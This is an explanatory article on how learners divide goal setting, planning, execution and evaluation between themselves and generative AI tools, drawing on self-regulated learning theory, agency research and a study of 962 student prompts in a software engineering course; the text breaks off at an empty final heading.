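# Who sets the goals when learners work with generative AI: delegation, control and the checking of results

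## What is handed over when a learner gives a task to an AI?

Generative AI tools, such as the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text, computer code and other material in response to a written request. Learners ask them to explain a theorem, suggest an essay topic, write the essay or mark it. In each case the learner delegates, or hands over, a step of a task or a decision about it to an AI system. A student who chooses a question and asks for a draft delegates the writing, while one who asks what to write about delegates a decision about what the work is for.

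Psychologists were studying how learners make such decisions decades before chatbots existed, and research on AI in education borrows much of their vocabulary. The decisions matter because students go to school partly to learn how to make them, and because a person who has never made them may struggle to judge whether an AI's answer is good.

### Five steps of a task

Most academic work divides into five steps. The first is goal setting, which means deciding what the result is for and what it must satisfy. Stating this explicitly, for oneself or for an AI system, is called goal specification. Planning is deciding how to reach the goal, and execution is doing the work. Monitoring is checking during the work whether it is progressing toward the goal. Evaluation is judging at the end whether the result meets the goal and is correct.

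An AI system can take over one part of a task without the rest. *Agentivism* (Yan and Gašević, 2026), a proposal for a new theory of learning, lists planning, drafting, explanation, evaluation and problem solving among the things that learners now delegate in part. Some of this delegation is older than chatbots. Adaptive tutoring programs, for example, plan the work by choosing the next exercise, which the student then solves. A student can also delegate only the evaluation, by writing an entire essay and then asking a chatbot whether it deserves a good mark.

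Each step of a task involves both labour and a decision, and these can go to different parties. A learner who asks an AI for ten possible essay questions and picks one has handed over the labour of thinking them up but kept the choice. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec, 2026) ties authority over a decision to whoever can initiate, veto or override it. By that test, chatbot users nearly always hold nearly all the authority, because they can reject any answer. But the ability to reject answers is of little use to a student who has no basis for deciding when to do so.

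### How the steps work in a learner who keeps them all

The educational psychologist Barry Zimmerman gave the best-known account of how these steps fit together. In *Becoming a Self-Regulated Learner* (2002), he defined self-regulated learning as the self-directed process by which learners turn mental abilities into academic skills, and he divided it into three phases.

In the first phase, forethought, the learner sets goals and picks strategies before trying to learn. In Zimmerman's example, a learner whose goal is to memorise a word list for a spelling test might break the words into syllables. The learner's beliefs also matter in this phase, such as whether they feel capable of learning the material and expect to gain anything from it.

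In the performance phase, the learner uses the strategies and monitors how they are doing. For example, an English speaker learning *pan*, the Spanish word for bread, might picture a bread pan. A boy who notices that he finishes homework faster alone than with a friend can test this by studying similar lessons both ways.

In the self-reflection that follows, the learner compares the result with a standard (an earlier performance, another person's, or an absolute mark) and looks for a cause. A student who blames a poor mathematics score on the wrong solution method has more reason to try again, using a different method, than one who blames fixed ability. The learner's conclusions then shape the forethought for the next attempt.

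In Zimmerman's model, goal setting and planning belong to forethought, execution and monitoring to performance, and evaluation to self-reflection. Self-reflection then informs the next round of forethought. If the model is right, a learner who hands evaluation to an AI also loses some of the information that would have improved the next round of planning.

*A Review of Self-regulated Learning* (Panadero, 2017) describes an experiment that tested the model with 50 college students shooting basketball free throws. Some groups were trained in one, two or all three phases, one group only practised, and one did neither. Groups trained in more phases scored better. However, each group had only about ten people, and a free throw either goes in or misses, whereas the quality of an essay is a matter of degree. In a study closer to the classroom, of 51 high-school seniors taking science, the higher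 achievers used more of the processes that Zimmerman describes, but this correlation does not show whether the processes produced the achievement.

Many learners skip these steps even without AI. Zimmerman's opening example is Tracy, a high-school student with a mathematics exam two weeks away. Her only goal is to do as well as she can. She has no study plan, and her standards are too vague for her to tell how well prepared she is. Any claim that AI takes planning away from students has to account for students like Tracy, who did little planning to begin with.

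*Classic and modern models of self-regulated learning* (Tinajero, Mayo and colleagues, 2024) summarises a model by the psychologists Philip Winne and Allyson Hadwin. In this model, learners put together a personal set of standards when they set their goals, then check their plan and later their results against it.

A learner can hand over each of the five steps separately, but the steps still depend on one another, because goal setting produces the standard for monitoring and evaluation. A learner who lets an AI system set the goal but still does the evaluation has to find a standard somewhere else.

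### Thinking about one's thinking, and handing it off

Checking one's own progress draws on metacognition, which Zimmerman defines as awareness and knowledge of one's own thinking. The term commonly also covers acting on that awareness, as when a student notices that they have not understood a page and rereads it.

Judging an essay is different from judging one's own understanding of its subject, but a student who writes alone can use the first to help with the second. If the student's paragraph about the alliances of 1914 is muddled, their understanding of those alliances probably is too. When a chatbot writes the paragraph, the student can't use its quality to judge their own understanding.

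In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert (2016) define the term as physical action taken to reduce the mental work a task requires. Examples include tilting the head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. The idea extends naturally to any outside resource that saves a person thinking, including chatbots.

Someone who sets a phone reminder still decides which appointment matters and when the alarm should sound, but a chatbot can take over such decisions too. Borchers and colleagues warn that learners who rely heavily on capable systems may stop regulating their own learning and leave it to the system, and so get less practice at it. Other researchers have coined the term "metacognitive laziness" for this habit. Borchers and colleagues present it as a risk that needs testing, since the evidence is still accumulating.

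Offloading and delegation overlap but are not the same. A student who delegates a draft and then traces every claim to its source may do more mental work than writing the draft would have taken. Offloading can also be useful. A physics student who uses a calculator for long division has more attention left for the physics.

### Who is in charge

Agency is the power to make decisions that matter about one's own task or learning. The psychologist Albert Bandura built a general theory of agency, and in *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency* (Bandura, 2018) he gives it three properties. People adopt goals and plans and picture the likely outcomes (forethought). They measure their conduct against standards they have adopted and respond to how it compares (self-reactiveness). They also examine their own capabilities, the soundness of their thoughts and the point of what they are pursuing (self-reflectiveness).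 These properties resemble Zimmerman's phases because Zimmerman's work grew out of research he did with Bandura.

Bandura's theory includes what he calls proxy agency, in which people get someone with the necessary knowledge or resources to act for them. An architect's client, for example, exercises agency over a house without drawing the plans. Yan and Gašević extend the idea to AI, which they regard as an unusually flexible and conversational proxy.

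Bandura's idea of acting through a proxy fits delegation to AI imperfectly. He had in mind areas of life that people cannot control directly, such as institutions and social conditions, whereas a student who delegates an essay could usually have written one. A proxy also acts for somebody who wants something. If the AI system supplies the aim as well as the work, it is hard to say what the student wanted beyond having the assignment finished.

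Agency is also easy to confuse with self-regulated learning and engagement. Models of self-regulated learning describe how learners plan and monitor when they control those processes. Borchers and colleagues use agency to ask whether learners have that control. They also distinguish agency from engagement. A student can click, answer and persist for an hour in a tutoring program that makes every choice about what comes next.

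### One essay, three ways

Suppose three first-year students have the same history assignment, which is to write 1,500 words on one cause of the First World War using at least four scholarly sources.

Ruth decides to ask whether railway timetables left Germany's leaders unable to stop in July 1914. She wants the essay to use the course reading list, answer the best objection to the timetable theory and commit to a verdict. She gives these criteria to a chatbot, has it outline and write the essay, and checks the draft against them.

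Omar asks the chatbot for a good question and an essay that answers it. He gets a competent essay on the alliance system, reads it through and decides whether it is good enough.

Kit pastes in the assignment brief and submits whatever comes out.

| Step | Ruth | Omar | Kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal setting | Ruth, within the teacher's brief | AI, within the teacher's brief | AI, within the teacher's brief |
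| Planning | AI | AI | AI |
| Execution | AI | AI | AI |
| Monitoring | AI, if anyone | AI, if anyone | AI, if anyone |
| Evaluation before submission | Ruth, against her own criteria | Omar, against the brief and his impression of the draft | Nobody |

The three middle rows are identical, so software that perfectly estimated how much of each essay came from an AI would give the same figure for all three students. It would give zero for the student who writes alone and lets a chatbot decide whether the result is good enough, although that student, unlike Ruth, has handed over the evaluation.

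Omar's evaluation is weaker than the table suggests. He can check dates and count the sources, but it is harder for him to judge whether the alliance system was a question worth asking, because his first idea of a good essay on the subject came from the draft he is evaluating. Ruth asked for an answer to the objection, so she can notice that her draft doesn't answer it. But to tell whether an answer is sound, she needs to know something about 1914, and she may have skipped the work that would have taught her.

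Neither the teacher, the learner nor the AI sets the goal alone. The teacher sets the topic, length and number of sources before anyone opens a chatbot, and evaluates the result afterwards. The learner sets whatever part of the goal the brief leaves open, which is a good deal in a university essay but may be almost nothing on a worksheet.

Kit's way of working is now possible for most coursework. Higher Ed Dive reported in August 2026 that a Massachusetts Institute of Technology committee had found that AI can already produce credible responses to almost any written assignment in the institute's undergraduate curriculum. AI agents, which carry out a series of actions toward a goal, can also submit the work. CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) relays reports from California community college faculty of agents that log in to the course website and complete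 quizzes and assignments for students. The Korea Daily's *AI cheating agent* (2026) describes an app that completes and submits college homework automatically. Outside a supervised room, learners can therefore increasingly choose which steps to do themselves.

### The product and the ability

An employee who has to summarise a contract by noon needs the summary itself. If it is accurate, the employer has little reason to care who or what wrote it. A history teacher assigns an essay on 1914 to give the student practice and to get some evidence that the practice worked, not to obtain the essay. Kit's submission provides neither the practice nor the evidence, however good it is.

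Yan and Gašević build their theory on this difference. They call success with AI support "assisted performance" when there is too little evidence that the learner has gained any lasting understanding. They contrast this with "durable human capability", which remains after the interaction and which the learner can explain, adapt and apply to new problems with less help. The simplest way to look for it is to measure unassisted performance, which is how well the person does without the AI. These definitions don't show how much people learn from AI-assisted work, but Yan and Gašević expect learners to gain from such work if they rebuild it into knowledge of their own. For example, Ruth could close the draft, reconstruct the timetable argument from memory and find out where she gets stuck.

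Zimmerman made a related argument about human help in 2002. He wrote that even if teachers could accommodate every student's limitations at every moment of the school day, their assistance could undermine the development of the student's ability to self-regulate. No teacher could give that much help, but a chatbot that answers at any hour comes fairly close. Zimmerman offered this as reasoning, without experimental evidence. Good teaching consists largely of help, but his worry applies only to help that is never withdrawn, unlike scaffolding, which is temporary support that lets learners do what they cannot yet do alone.

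How much a learner loses by delegating a step depends on which ability the assignment is supposed to build. A biology student who has an AI system format the bibliography loses almost nothing, while a trainee librarian who does the same might miss what the assignment was meant to teach. Ruth's case involves at least two abilities. She mostly handed over the reasoning about historical evidence, but she got some practice at deciding what is worth asking and what would count as a good answer.

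Workers and learners differ in their purposes, and the same person can switch from one purpose to the other within an hour. Zimmerman pointed out that adults often have to learn a new job informally, by watching skilled colleagues and practising. A junior lawyer who delegates every contract summary delivers the summaries without getting the practice needed to learn the job. Even a lawyer with nothing left to learn about contracts has to vouch for the summary, and needs enough skill to recognise a bad one.

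## Where should the line between learner and AI fall?

Engineers had to decide how much of a task to leave to a machine long before teachers did. In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens described ten levels of automation, from a computer that gives no help to one that decides and acts without human input. They added that the level can differ for each part of a job. For example, a machine might gather and sort information by itself while a person decides what to do about it.

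*Tools or crutches?* (Balzan, Angeli and colleagues, 2026) applies a shorter scale, by Simmler and Frischknecht, to education. At the first level, the system suggests options and a person picks one. At the second, it acts once a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person vetoes the action. At the fourth, it acts and reports afterwards, and at the fifth, it acts alone.

Inge Molenaar, who studies AI in education at Radboud University, adapted the car industry's six levels of automation to schools in a chapter for the OECD (2021). According to *Six Grades of Automation*, a summary from the Technical University of Munich, her levels run from full control by the teacher to full control by the technology, and full automation may not be appropriate in education. A school could use them to judge how much of a teacher's work a product takes over. They are less useful for deciding what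 Omar should do himself, because neither end of the range is full control by the learner.

Chatbots are also hard to place at a single level of the scale. Balzan and colleagues point out that even one that only proposes spelling corrections produces them without human involvement. That puts it at the top, although the writer still accepts or rejects every correction.

### One decision at a time

Borchers and colleagues avoid this problem by classifying decisions instead of systems. Their Agency Allocation Framework lists five things that researchers should record about how a learning system divides control, preferably before collecting data. They demonstrate it with the example of a student who gets stuck while using a tutoring program. It works equally well for the more routine decision of what to practise next.

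Suppose Nadia, who is 15, has just solved a quadratic equation, and her AI tutor shows her another. The first step is to specify the decision, here the choice of her next exercise. This choice comes up dozens of times a week, though it looks trivial.

The second step is to identify who takes part in the decision and who can initiate, veto or override it. The exam board put quadratics on the syllabus, the teacher assigned the unit, and the tutor's algorithm ranks the exercises. If Nadia can press "skip", she has a veto. But if the tutor then picks the replacement, she can't initiate anything, so to get a word problem she has to keep skipping until one turns up.

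Control also depends on the choice architecture, meaning the way the software presents the options. Nadia can skip whether "skip" is next to the "next" button or hidden two menus down, but she will probably skip less often when it is hidden and "next" is large. Borchers and colleagues argue that a prominent hint button moves effective control toward the system, while a design in which students must ask for help leaves more of the decision with them. It also matters whether the tutor explains its choice, for instance by telling Nadia that she got three of the last five quadratics wrong.

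The fourth step covers evidence and accountability. The tutor's logs might show that Nadia accepted 200 exercises in a row. She may trust the tutor, she may not care, or she may never have found the skip option. The logs fit all of these explanations, so researchers have to list them and say how they would tell them apart. They also have to say who is answerable if Nadia reaches the exam without ever having seen a word problem.

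Finally, researchers choose the period over which to judge the consequences. The tutor may well make better choices than Nadia over one evening, but if it keeps choosing for a year, she may get little practice at noticing her own weak spots, which she will need to do when she revises without it. Borchers and colleagues suspect that such effects differ between students, and that those who already regulate their learning well stand to gain the most.

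If Nadia worked hard on exercises that the tutor chose, that would show engagement, not agency. A student can also exercise agency without seeming engaged, for example by putting off an assignment as part of a sensible plan. Borchers and colleagues searched the papers of one conference on large-scale learning and found ten studies related to learner agency, none of which measured agency itself. The researchers had used stand-ins such as help-seeking or self-regulation.

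Borchers and colleagues also distinguish agency from learner control. Learner control usually refers to the choices that a program gives its user, without specifying who else helps decide or how the program presents the options. If a program offers Nadia a menu of five nearly identical quadratics, she has some learner control, but her choice makes almost no difference.

The framework describes where authority lies without settling where it should lie, and the authors say they are not arguing for more or less automation. They do favour what they call "bounded agency", which means giving learners a few choices that they can understand and that make a difference, showing them the trade-offs, and letting them reverse a choice where possible. Nadia's tutor might offer three exercises, each with a note on what it practises, and let her pick. This is a proposal for research, and the authors have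 not yet tested whether it works better than leaving the choice to the algorithm.

### What the learner has to keep

Yan and Gašević draw a more definite line in their theory, Agentivism. They hold that delegation can preserve learning when the learner frames the problem, sets the criteria and decides what counts as acceptable reasoning or evidence. It undermines learning when those functions "silently migrate to the system" and the learner mostly selects or accepts fluent answers. On this account, Ruth's delegation can preserve her learning because she chose her question and criteria, whereas Omar's undermines his.

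The argument is that a student who frames the problem practises skills she will later need when working alone. Yan and Gašević also want her to check what the AI contributes and then rebuild it into knowledge of her own. Ruth has framed the problem and done some of the checking, but none of the rebuilding.

Yan and Gašević draw six testable predictions from their theory. One is that tools requiring learners to verify or justify what they accept will improve later performance on new problems, even if the tools are less convenient. Another is that repeated easy delegation, without reworking the output, will leave people more dependent on AI and worse at judging their own competence.

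The prediction that matters most for where to draw the line is harder to test. Yan and Gašević expect students to learn more when the AI leaves framing, criteria and justification to them than when it gives a direct answer that settles all three. That comparison changes both who sets the goal and whether the AI supplies a finished answer. The two can vary separately, since Ruth set the goal and still received a finished essay. An experiment would need four groups to separate their effects, with either the student or the AI setting the goal and the AI giving either hints or a full answer. If most of the benefit came from the hints, the case for making students set their own goals would be much weaker.

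In *A qualitative systematic review on AI empowered self-regulated learning in higher education*, Lan and Zhou (2025) consider who regulates the student's learning. In what they call human-centred regulation, students steer their own learning and use AI for information and tools. In AI-centred regulation, the system uses the student's data to work out a cycle of goals, actions and feedback. Lan and Zhou think the main form of support should be regulation through interaction between student and AI, with the AI's goals aligned to the student's.

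Petrucco (2026), in *Delegators or Self-regulators?*, makes Lan and Zhou's position sound stronger than it was, citing them as saying that human-centred regulation should remain the predominant form. Even their milder original claim goes beyond the evidence in their review. It covered 14 studies, and to judge by their summaries, none compared learning regulated by students with learning regulated by an AI. Only three of the 14 tools supported goal setting, performance and reflection together, so researchers have had few chances to observe an AI running the whole cycle. The review's one warning against leaving the planning to software is that some students followed an AI system's recommendations and still missed their goals.

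*Generative AI, Cognitive Offloading, and Learner Agency in Higher Education*, a larger review, reaches a similar position. It covers 123 studies, 118 of which contributed to a theme about how generative AI may support learners' agency. The benefits tended to be conditional on students making the decisions and doing the reflection themselves. The count shows that this idea is common among researchers, but it doesn't show that keeping those decisions caused the benefits, since students who insist on making their own decisions may also be better students.

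### Who formed the intention?

The argument so far has assumed that someone can tell which decisions the learner made. In *Generativism*, a rival proposal for a theory of learning, Li and Zheng (2026) doubt that decisions can be divided so clearly between learner and AI. They define learning with AI as the deliberate building of knowledge through repeated exchanges between a person and a system, and they call the sharing of cognitive work in those exchanges "distributed agency". In their view, agency doesn't pass from the learner to the AI, and neither has all of it.

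Suppose Ruth's chatbot mentions that historians also argue about Russia's mobilisation, and she changes her question to cover it. Li and Zheng would say that she and the chatbot influenced each other, which seems fair. They still want her to decide deliberately what to delegate and to watch how delegating it affects her learning. They also hold her fully responsible for the essay's accuracy and ethical use, however much of it the chatbot wrote.

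But "they influenced each other" is true of almost any conversation with a chatbot, including Omar's. Li and Zheng say that nobody has tested their framework. They cite a survey of 299 science and engineering students to support the idea that the division of work affects learning. Students who trusted generative AI more and used it more routinely tended to report less reflection and critical thinking. Li and Zheng acknowledge that the survey didn't measure distributed agency directly.

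They also cite Vaccaro and colleagues, who pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were more promising when the task was to create content. So a school can't assume that keeping students involved in decisions will improve the work they hand in. The reason to involve them has to be what they learn, or the value of deciding for oneself.

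The psychologist Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, describes more precisely what an AI might change. Kong divides the sense of agency, the experience of being in control, into three levels. Decision-level agency is the experience of forming an intention and committing to it. Action-level agency is the experience of controlling one's own movements, and outcome-level agency is the experience of causing something to happen in the world. Psychologists have mostly studied the outcome level, with experiments in which people press a button and hear a tone.

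Kong argues that generative AI can intervene before a learner has decided anything. It can make some options more noticeable than others, frame the trade-offs and supply convincing-sounding reasons. A book can do this too, but a chatbot also adapts its suggestions to each reply while the person is still thinking. Omar may type every request and press "submit" himself, yet his intention may have formed around the chatbot's first suggestion. Borchers and colleagues treat this partly as a question of choice architecture. Kong adds that the authority to reject an option does little to protect a learner whose preference the AI has already helped to form.

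Kong predicts that people who adopt an AI's suggestion will feel less like the author of their decision, but just as much in control of its outcome. This still needs testing, and even a positive result would not show how much control people actually have, because feelings of agency are unreliable evidence of it. *Rethinking personhood and agency* points out that people can feel in control when they are not, and can fail to feel in control when they play a central part. Stage magic relies on the first error, and *Forced Yet Free* (2026) uses Kong's three levels to analyse "forcing", in which a magician steers a spectator toward a particular choice.

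People who give orders are likely to make the opposite error. Earlier research found that people who tell someone else to act may feel agency over the action that follows but not over its result. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) replaced the second person with a computer and also reports a lack of agency in people's immediate feeling, before they stop to judge. Ruth might therefore feel that the essay isn't hers, even though she set its goal, while Omar might feel that the question was his own idea. A survey asking students whether they felt in control could rank the two in the wrong order.

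### Depending on help by choice

Students can rely heavily on AI and still be autonomous, as self-determination theory defines the term. The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed this theory to explain motivation. It holds that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence and connection with others. Autonomy here means acting willingly and endorsing what one does, and its opposite is pressure rather than dependence. Someone who freely hires a mountain guide, for example, is acting autonomously even though they depend on the guide for almost everything.

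Balzan and colleagues build on this theory. They describe an autonomous learner as someone who is good at strategic delegation, who knows when to rely on outside systems and when to keep or take back "cognitive agency", or control over one's own thinking. They also think that feeling willing is too narrow a test of autonomy, so they add epistemic autonomy, the ability to evaluate knowledge critically, and political autonomy, the ability to govern oneself and question those in power. A student freed from drudgery might also lose some of her ability to judge what she reads.

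Balzan and colleagues propose that teachers draw up an "autonomy budget" listing who holds which kind of autonomy before and after an AI tool is introduced. Their examples range from looking up facts, to asking for the pros and cons of an issue, to asking for the solution to a programming exercise. When students ask for pros and cons, the system selects the points, and they can judge only the ones it includes. When they ask for the programming solution, they can run the code to see whether it works, so even the checking takes no thought. They conclude that someone freed from learning in this way is hardly a student any more.

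The budget metaphor has limits. Balzan and colleagues call autonomy a limited resource, but they also say that adding an AI can increase the total. They advise teachers to describe autonomy without measuring it, so nobody can calculate whether a gain of one kind outweighs a loss of another. Treating autonomy as a budget is more useful for noticing a loss that a rise in confidence might hide.

Some evidence suggests that learners can become more autonomous even when AI is heavily involved in their teaching. Li and Chang (2026), in *Agentic AI as a dual-role lecturer and teaching assistant*, followed 120 Taiwanese undergraduates learning English for 16 weeks. Half had an AI lecturer and an AI teaching assistant, and they gained more than the other half in learner autonomy, self-regulation strategies and intrinsic motivation. The effect on autonomy was large, with group membership accounting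 for about a quarter of the otherwise unexplained variation. But Li and Chang assigned whole classes instead of individuals, so other differences between the classes may have contributed. The comparison also can't show which decisions the students kept, or whether those decisions explain the gain.

When Omar lets a chatbot set his goal, he decides to delegate but leaves the chatbot to decide what the essay should ask. Choosing to delegate is an exercise of agency if he knows what he is giving up and can take it back. But he hasn't exercised agency over the question itself, and only choosing it himself would give him practice at choosing historical questions.

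Learners sometimes delegate a goal without deciding to. Omar does this if his word processor displays an essay question before he has asked for one and he starts writing about it. Habit can have a similar effect over time. A student might have good reasons for delegating the question on each of 30 assignments, yet finish her degree unable to think of one herself, which she never chose. This is why Borchers and colleagues ask researchers to specify the time period before they judge whether a system supports agency.

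### Criteria from a beginner

Yan and Gašević want learners to set the criteria, but beginners know the least about what good work looks like. Ruth asked for an answer to the best objection to her theory because she knew that historical theories attract objections. A student who has never read a historical argument wouldn't think to ask for that. Beginners who use chatbots rarely state any constraints.

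Borchers and colleagues warn that more choice can increase the burden of deciding and lower performance, especially for novices, and that learners often don't want much choice. The most direct evidence they cite is an experiment by Xie and colleagues, who built a self-directed Python programming course. Some learners had more freedom to choose than others, and some of those with more freedom also had better information to guide their choices. More freedom and information went with greater engagement and motivation, but not with better learning, which Xie and colleagues blamed on the extra work of making decisions.

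Two small studies in Lan and Zhou's review fit this pattern. In one, 99 first-year university students learned about number systems from either a chatbot or conventional teaching. The chatbot group did no better on the test but reported more intrinsic motivation, which the researchers linked to a sense of choice. In the other, 21 engineering students used a coaching chatbot for exam anxiety. Those who could type freely formed a stronger bond with it, but the version with ready-made answers guided students through the process better and made it easier to start. Neither study asked beginners to set criteria for academic work, so they support the general point about choice more than the specific point about setting goals.

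Specifying a goal means saying what a result is for and what standards it must meet. A beginner can often supply the purpose. Nadia knows whether she wants to pass on Friday or finally understand why factorising works, and her tutor can only guess. The standards are harder for her to supply, because whether a proof is valid or a source is reliable depends on a discipline she has only begun to learn. A teacher can provide them in a marking guide, and Nadia can practise applying them before she has to write her own. She would then set the purpose from the start and take over the standards as she improves.

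This arrangement counts as scaffolding only if the teacher eventually removes the guide. A student who always receives the criteria may become good at applying them but never learn to write them. The arrangement also suggests a limit on Agentivism's prediction, since beginners who set their own criteria may learn less at first than beginners who borrow good ones, even if the order reverses later. A one-afternoon experiment would miss that reversal.

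### Making people keep control

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices for that person's own good. If Omar is an adult who prefers to let a chatbot choose his essay question, a rule or tool that makes him choose it himself looks paternalistic.

Schools interfere with students' choices all the time. The assignment already requires Omar to write 1,500 words on a subject he might not have picked. Asking him to find his own question adds one more requirement of the same kind, and he arguably consented to such requirements by enrolling at a university. The consent argument is weaker for Nadia, who has to attend school, but most people accept more paternalism toward a 15-year-old. Some requirements aren't paternalistic. A nursing student has to work out drug doses without AI partly for the sake of her future patients.

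The objection is stronger outside formal education. An accountant who wants a short program to tidy a spreadsheet may not want to become a programmer. A chatbot that insisted on asking him to state his learning goals would be a nuisance, and its designers would be replacing his idea of a good life with their own. Yan and Gašević don't ask for this, since they say explicitly that learners need not always minimise delegation. Their theory explains what the accountant would have to do to learn, but it is up to him whether he should want to.

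Forcing learners to set their own goals may also defeat the purpose. Balzan and colleagues cite research across cultures and fields of work in which motivation based on pressure was associated with worse performance, and motivation based on self-determined goals or interest with better performance. A student who must fill in a box marked "my goal" before the chatbot will reply may just type "finish homework". She has then formally set a goal without learning anything or becoming more autonomous. However, the research on pressure mostly concerns teachers and managers, and people may react differently to a text box.

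A softer approach is to change the default. A chatbot could ask Omar what interests him about 1914 before it suggests a question, and let him skip that step with one click. Under the Agency Allocation Framework, he would keep his veto, and the choice architecture would make delegating the goal a deliberate act. Tutors that withhold an answer until the student has tried are a harder case, because they protect the student's ability by removing the option to get the answer immediately.

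Disputes over where to draw the line often mix claims that evidence could settle with claims that it could not.

| Claim | Made by | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Learners gain more when they frame the problem and set the criteria | Yan and Gašević | Empirical; no clean test yet |
| AI suggestions weaken the feeling of having decided for oneself | Kong | Empirical; untested |
| Extra choice can burden beginners without improving their learning | Borchers and colleagues | Empirical; some support |
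| Learners stay responsible for work that they produce with AI | Li and Zheng | Value judgement |
| An AI's goals should follow the learner's | Lan and Zhou | Value judgement, partly resting on expected benefits for learning |
| Education should produce people who can question those in power | Balzan and colleagues | Value judgement |

Many writers assume that agency is valuable. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and Kizilcec, 2026), a report on a meeting of researchers from several fields, starts from the position that human agency is crucial in education, then discusses the practical dilemmas of protecting it. That is a reasonable starting point, but experiments on test scores can't show that it is correct.

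Imagining a tutor that sets every goal for its students can show which kind of claim someone is making. Years later, these imagined students know more than their peers and are just as good at setting goals and judging work without help. Yan and Gašević would have little reason to object, because they measure success by the ability that remains when the support is gone. Someone who thinks students are entitled to a say in their own education would still object, however well the students did.

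## How much do students hand over, and at which steps?

Ruth, Omar and Kit are fictional, so researchers need records of what real students type to find out how common each way of working is. They have used students' journals of their AI use, conversations stored by an AI company, and chats that students hand in with their homework. They have also interviewed students about their habits.

### 962 prompts from one course

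*Who Is Doing the Thinking?* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) analysed 962 prompts from a first-year software engineering course at the University of Sydney. The course allowed AI and taught students how to use it. Student teams planned and designed an app, then built it with a tool that requires little programming. From week 4, each student had to submit a weekly journal containing their prompts or declare that they had not used AI. The journals earned no marks, and the teachers promised never to lower anyone's mark because of them. Of the 145 students, 105 submitted prompts and 40 declared that they had not used AI at all.

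Shakiba and Chaffey designed the Human Agency Depth Taxonomy to classify what the student put into each prompt, regardless of the AI's reply. Its six tiers are based on combinations of how much the student says about their own project, whether the request concerns one component or the wider system, and whether the student or the AI defines the problem.

| Tier | What the student does | Sample prompt | Share of prompts |
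|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Delegating the problem | Forwards a task without adding anything to it | "fix it" | 15.8% |
| 1. Looking up knowledge | Asks a question that has the same answer for any student | "What is a primary key?" | 25.1% |
| 2. Requesting components | Asks for one part and says what it is for | "Write a formula that counts the volunteers on duty." | 17.9% |
| 3. Specifying constraints | Asks for a part and states what the wider system requires of it | "Design an assignments table that links to our incidents list and allows several volunteers per incident." | 5.3% |
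| 4. Analysing existing systems | Presents evidence from something they built and asks for a diagnosis | "this formula returns blank when the volunteer list is empty" | 12.4% |
| 5. Exploring designs | Sets out alternatives or constraints to explore, and keeps the decision | "Volunteers may lose signal at sea. What are the trade-offs between storing reports on the phone and sending them as texts?" | 23.6% |

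The sample prompts for tiers 0, 1 and 4 are Shakiba and Chaffey's own, and the other three are illustrations of their definitions.

Students often paste in an assignment brief, which makes a prompt long and specific without any effort from them. To account for this, coders imagine deleting the pasted teaching material. If nothing remains that helps to frame or solve the problem, the prompt counts as delegation, however long it is. Kit's pasted brief would count as delegation, and so would Omar's request for a good question and an essay that answers it. Ruth's list of criteria would come closest to specifying constraints.

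By this measure, 84.2% of the prompts contained some contribution from the student. But the measure counts even factual lookups such as "What is a primary key?", which are a good use of a chatbot but reveal little about who is making the decisions. Without the lookups, about 59% of the prompts contained something about the student's own project.

The 5.3% for specifying constraints is striking because the lecturers had taught students several times how to state requirements and success criteria. But the figure depends heavily on Shakiba's judgement. Shakiba coded all the prompts, and Chaffey independently coded a random sample of 261. They agreed on 87.4% of the sample. In 29 of their 33 disagreements, Shakiba chose "exploring designs" where Chaffey chose "specifying constraints". If all the prompts had been coded Chaffey's way, the share would have been roughly 16%, about three times as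 high but still a minority.

### The same student in different weeks

Students' requests changed as the project went on. In week 4, when the teams were working out what their app had to do, 48% of their prompts were for exploring designs. From week 9 the share was between 5% and 12%. Requests to analyse an existing system rose from 6% in week 4 to 25% in week 13. Lookups peaked at 53% in week 9, when the lectures turned to quality engineering and automated deployment.

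Much of this is unsurprising, because a team can't ask what is wrong with an app before it has built one. Shakiba and Chaffey therefore warn against ranking the tiers and treating a student's move from tier 5 to tier 4 as a decline. They also can't separate the effect of the project phase from the effect of the teaching that went with it. Week 4, for instance, included a lesson on using chatbots to work out requirements.

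Pure delegation made up 19.8% of prompts in weeks with a quiz, a due date or a demonstration, against 13.3% in other weeks, though deadlines may not have led students to delegate more. The difference is statistically significant if each of the 962 prompts counts as an independent observation, but some students wrote far more prompts than others. If a few habitual delegators recorded extra prompts in deadline weeks, the overall share would rise without anyone changing how they worked.

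When Shakiba and Chaffey allowed for this by clustering the prompts by student, their estimate of the odds of delegation in deadline weeks fell from 1.61 to 1.28 times the odds in other weeks (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.75). The data are therefore consistent with anything from a slight drop in delegation near deadlines to a considerable rise. Among the 27 students who kept their journals most regularly, 12 delegated more in deadline weeks, eight delegated less and seven showed no change.

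Those 27 students also varied in how much they delegated from one prompt to the next. The median student used five of the six tiers. Twenty-one students delegated a problem outright at least once, but only six did so more often than anything else. In a statistical model of their 608 prompts, differences between students accounted for 32% of the variance in tier, and variation among each student's own prompts accounted for the other 68%.

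Shakiba and Chaffey conclude that agency depended more on the phase of work than on the student. The 68% doesn't support this, because their model had already adjusted for phase. The figure is the variation left among prompts that one student wrote during the same phase, and the coding method probably adds to it. They coded each prompt without looking at the earlier ones, so a student who described her data model in detail and then typed "try again" would drop from a high tier to the lowest. The 68% is better evidence against sorting students into "delegators" and "thinkers".

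Hardman (2026), in *How to Design Around Cognitive Offloading*, reports that Yiran Cui and colleagues found that circumstances had a much larger effect. They asked 24 university students to explain the reasoning behind each of the 688 messages they had sent in 120 AI conversations. When the students were working toward deadlines and grades, 64.6% of their AI use replaced their own thinking, compared with 5.3% when they were exploring something out of interest.

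This result is consistent with the weak deadline effect in Sydney. Cui and colleagues compared graded work with work done out of curiosity, whereas Shakiba and Chaffey compared weeks within a course that students had to pass. A nearby due date may make little difference when the whole course counts toward a grade.

Hardman also reports that students never judged the quality of ideas or built on them in the 127 messages where they used AI as a replacement. This may partly follow from the definition, since researchers would be unlikely to classify a conversation as replacement if the student kept criticising the AI's ideas.

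### Who is doing the creating?

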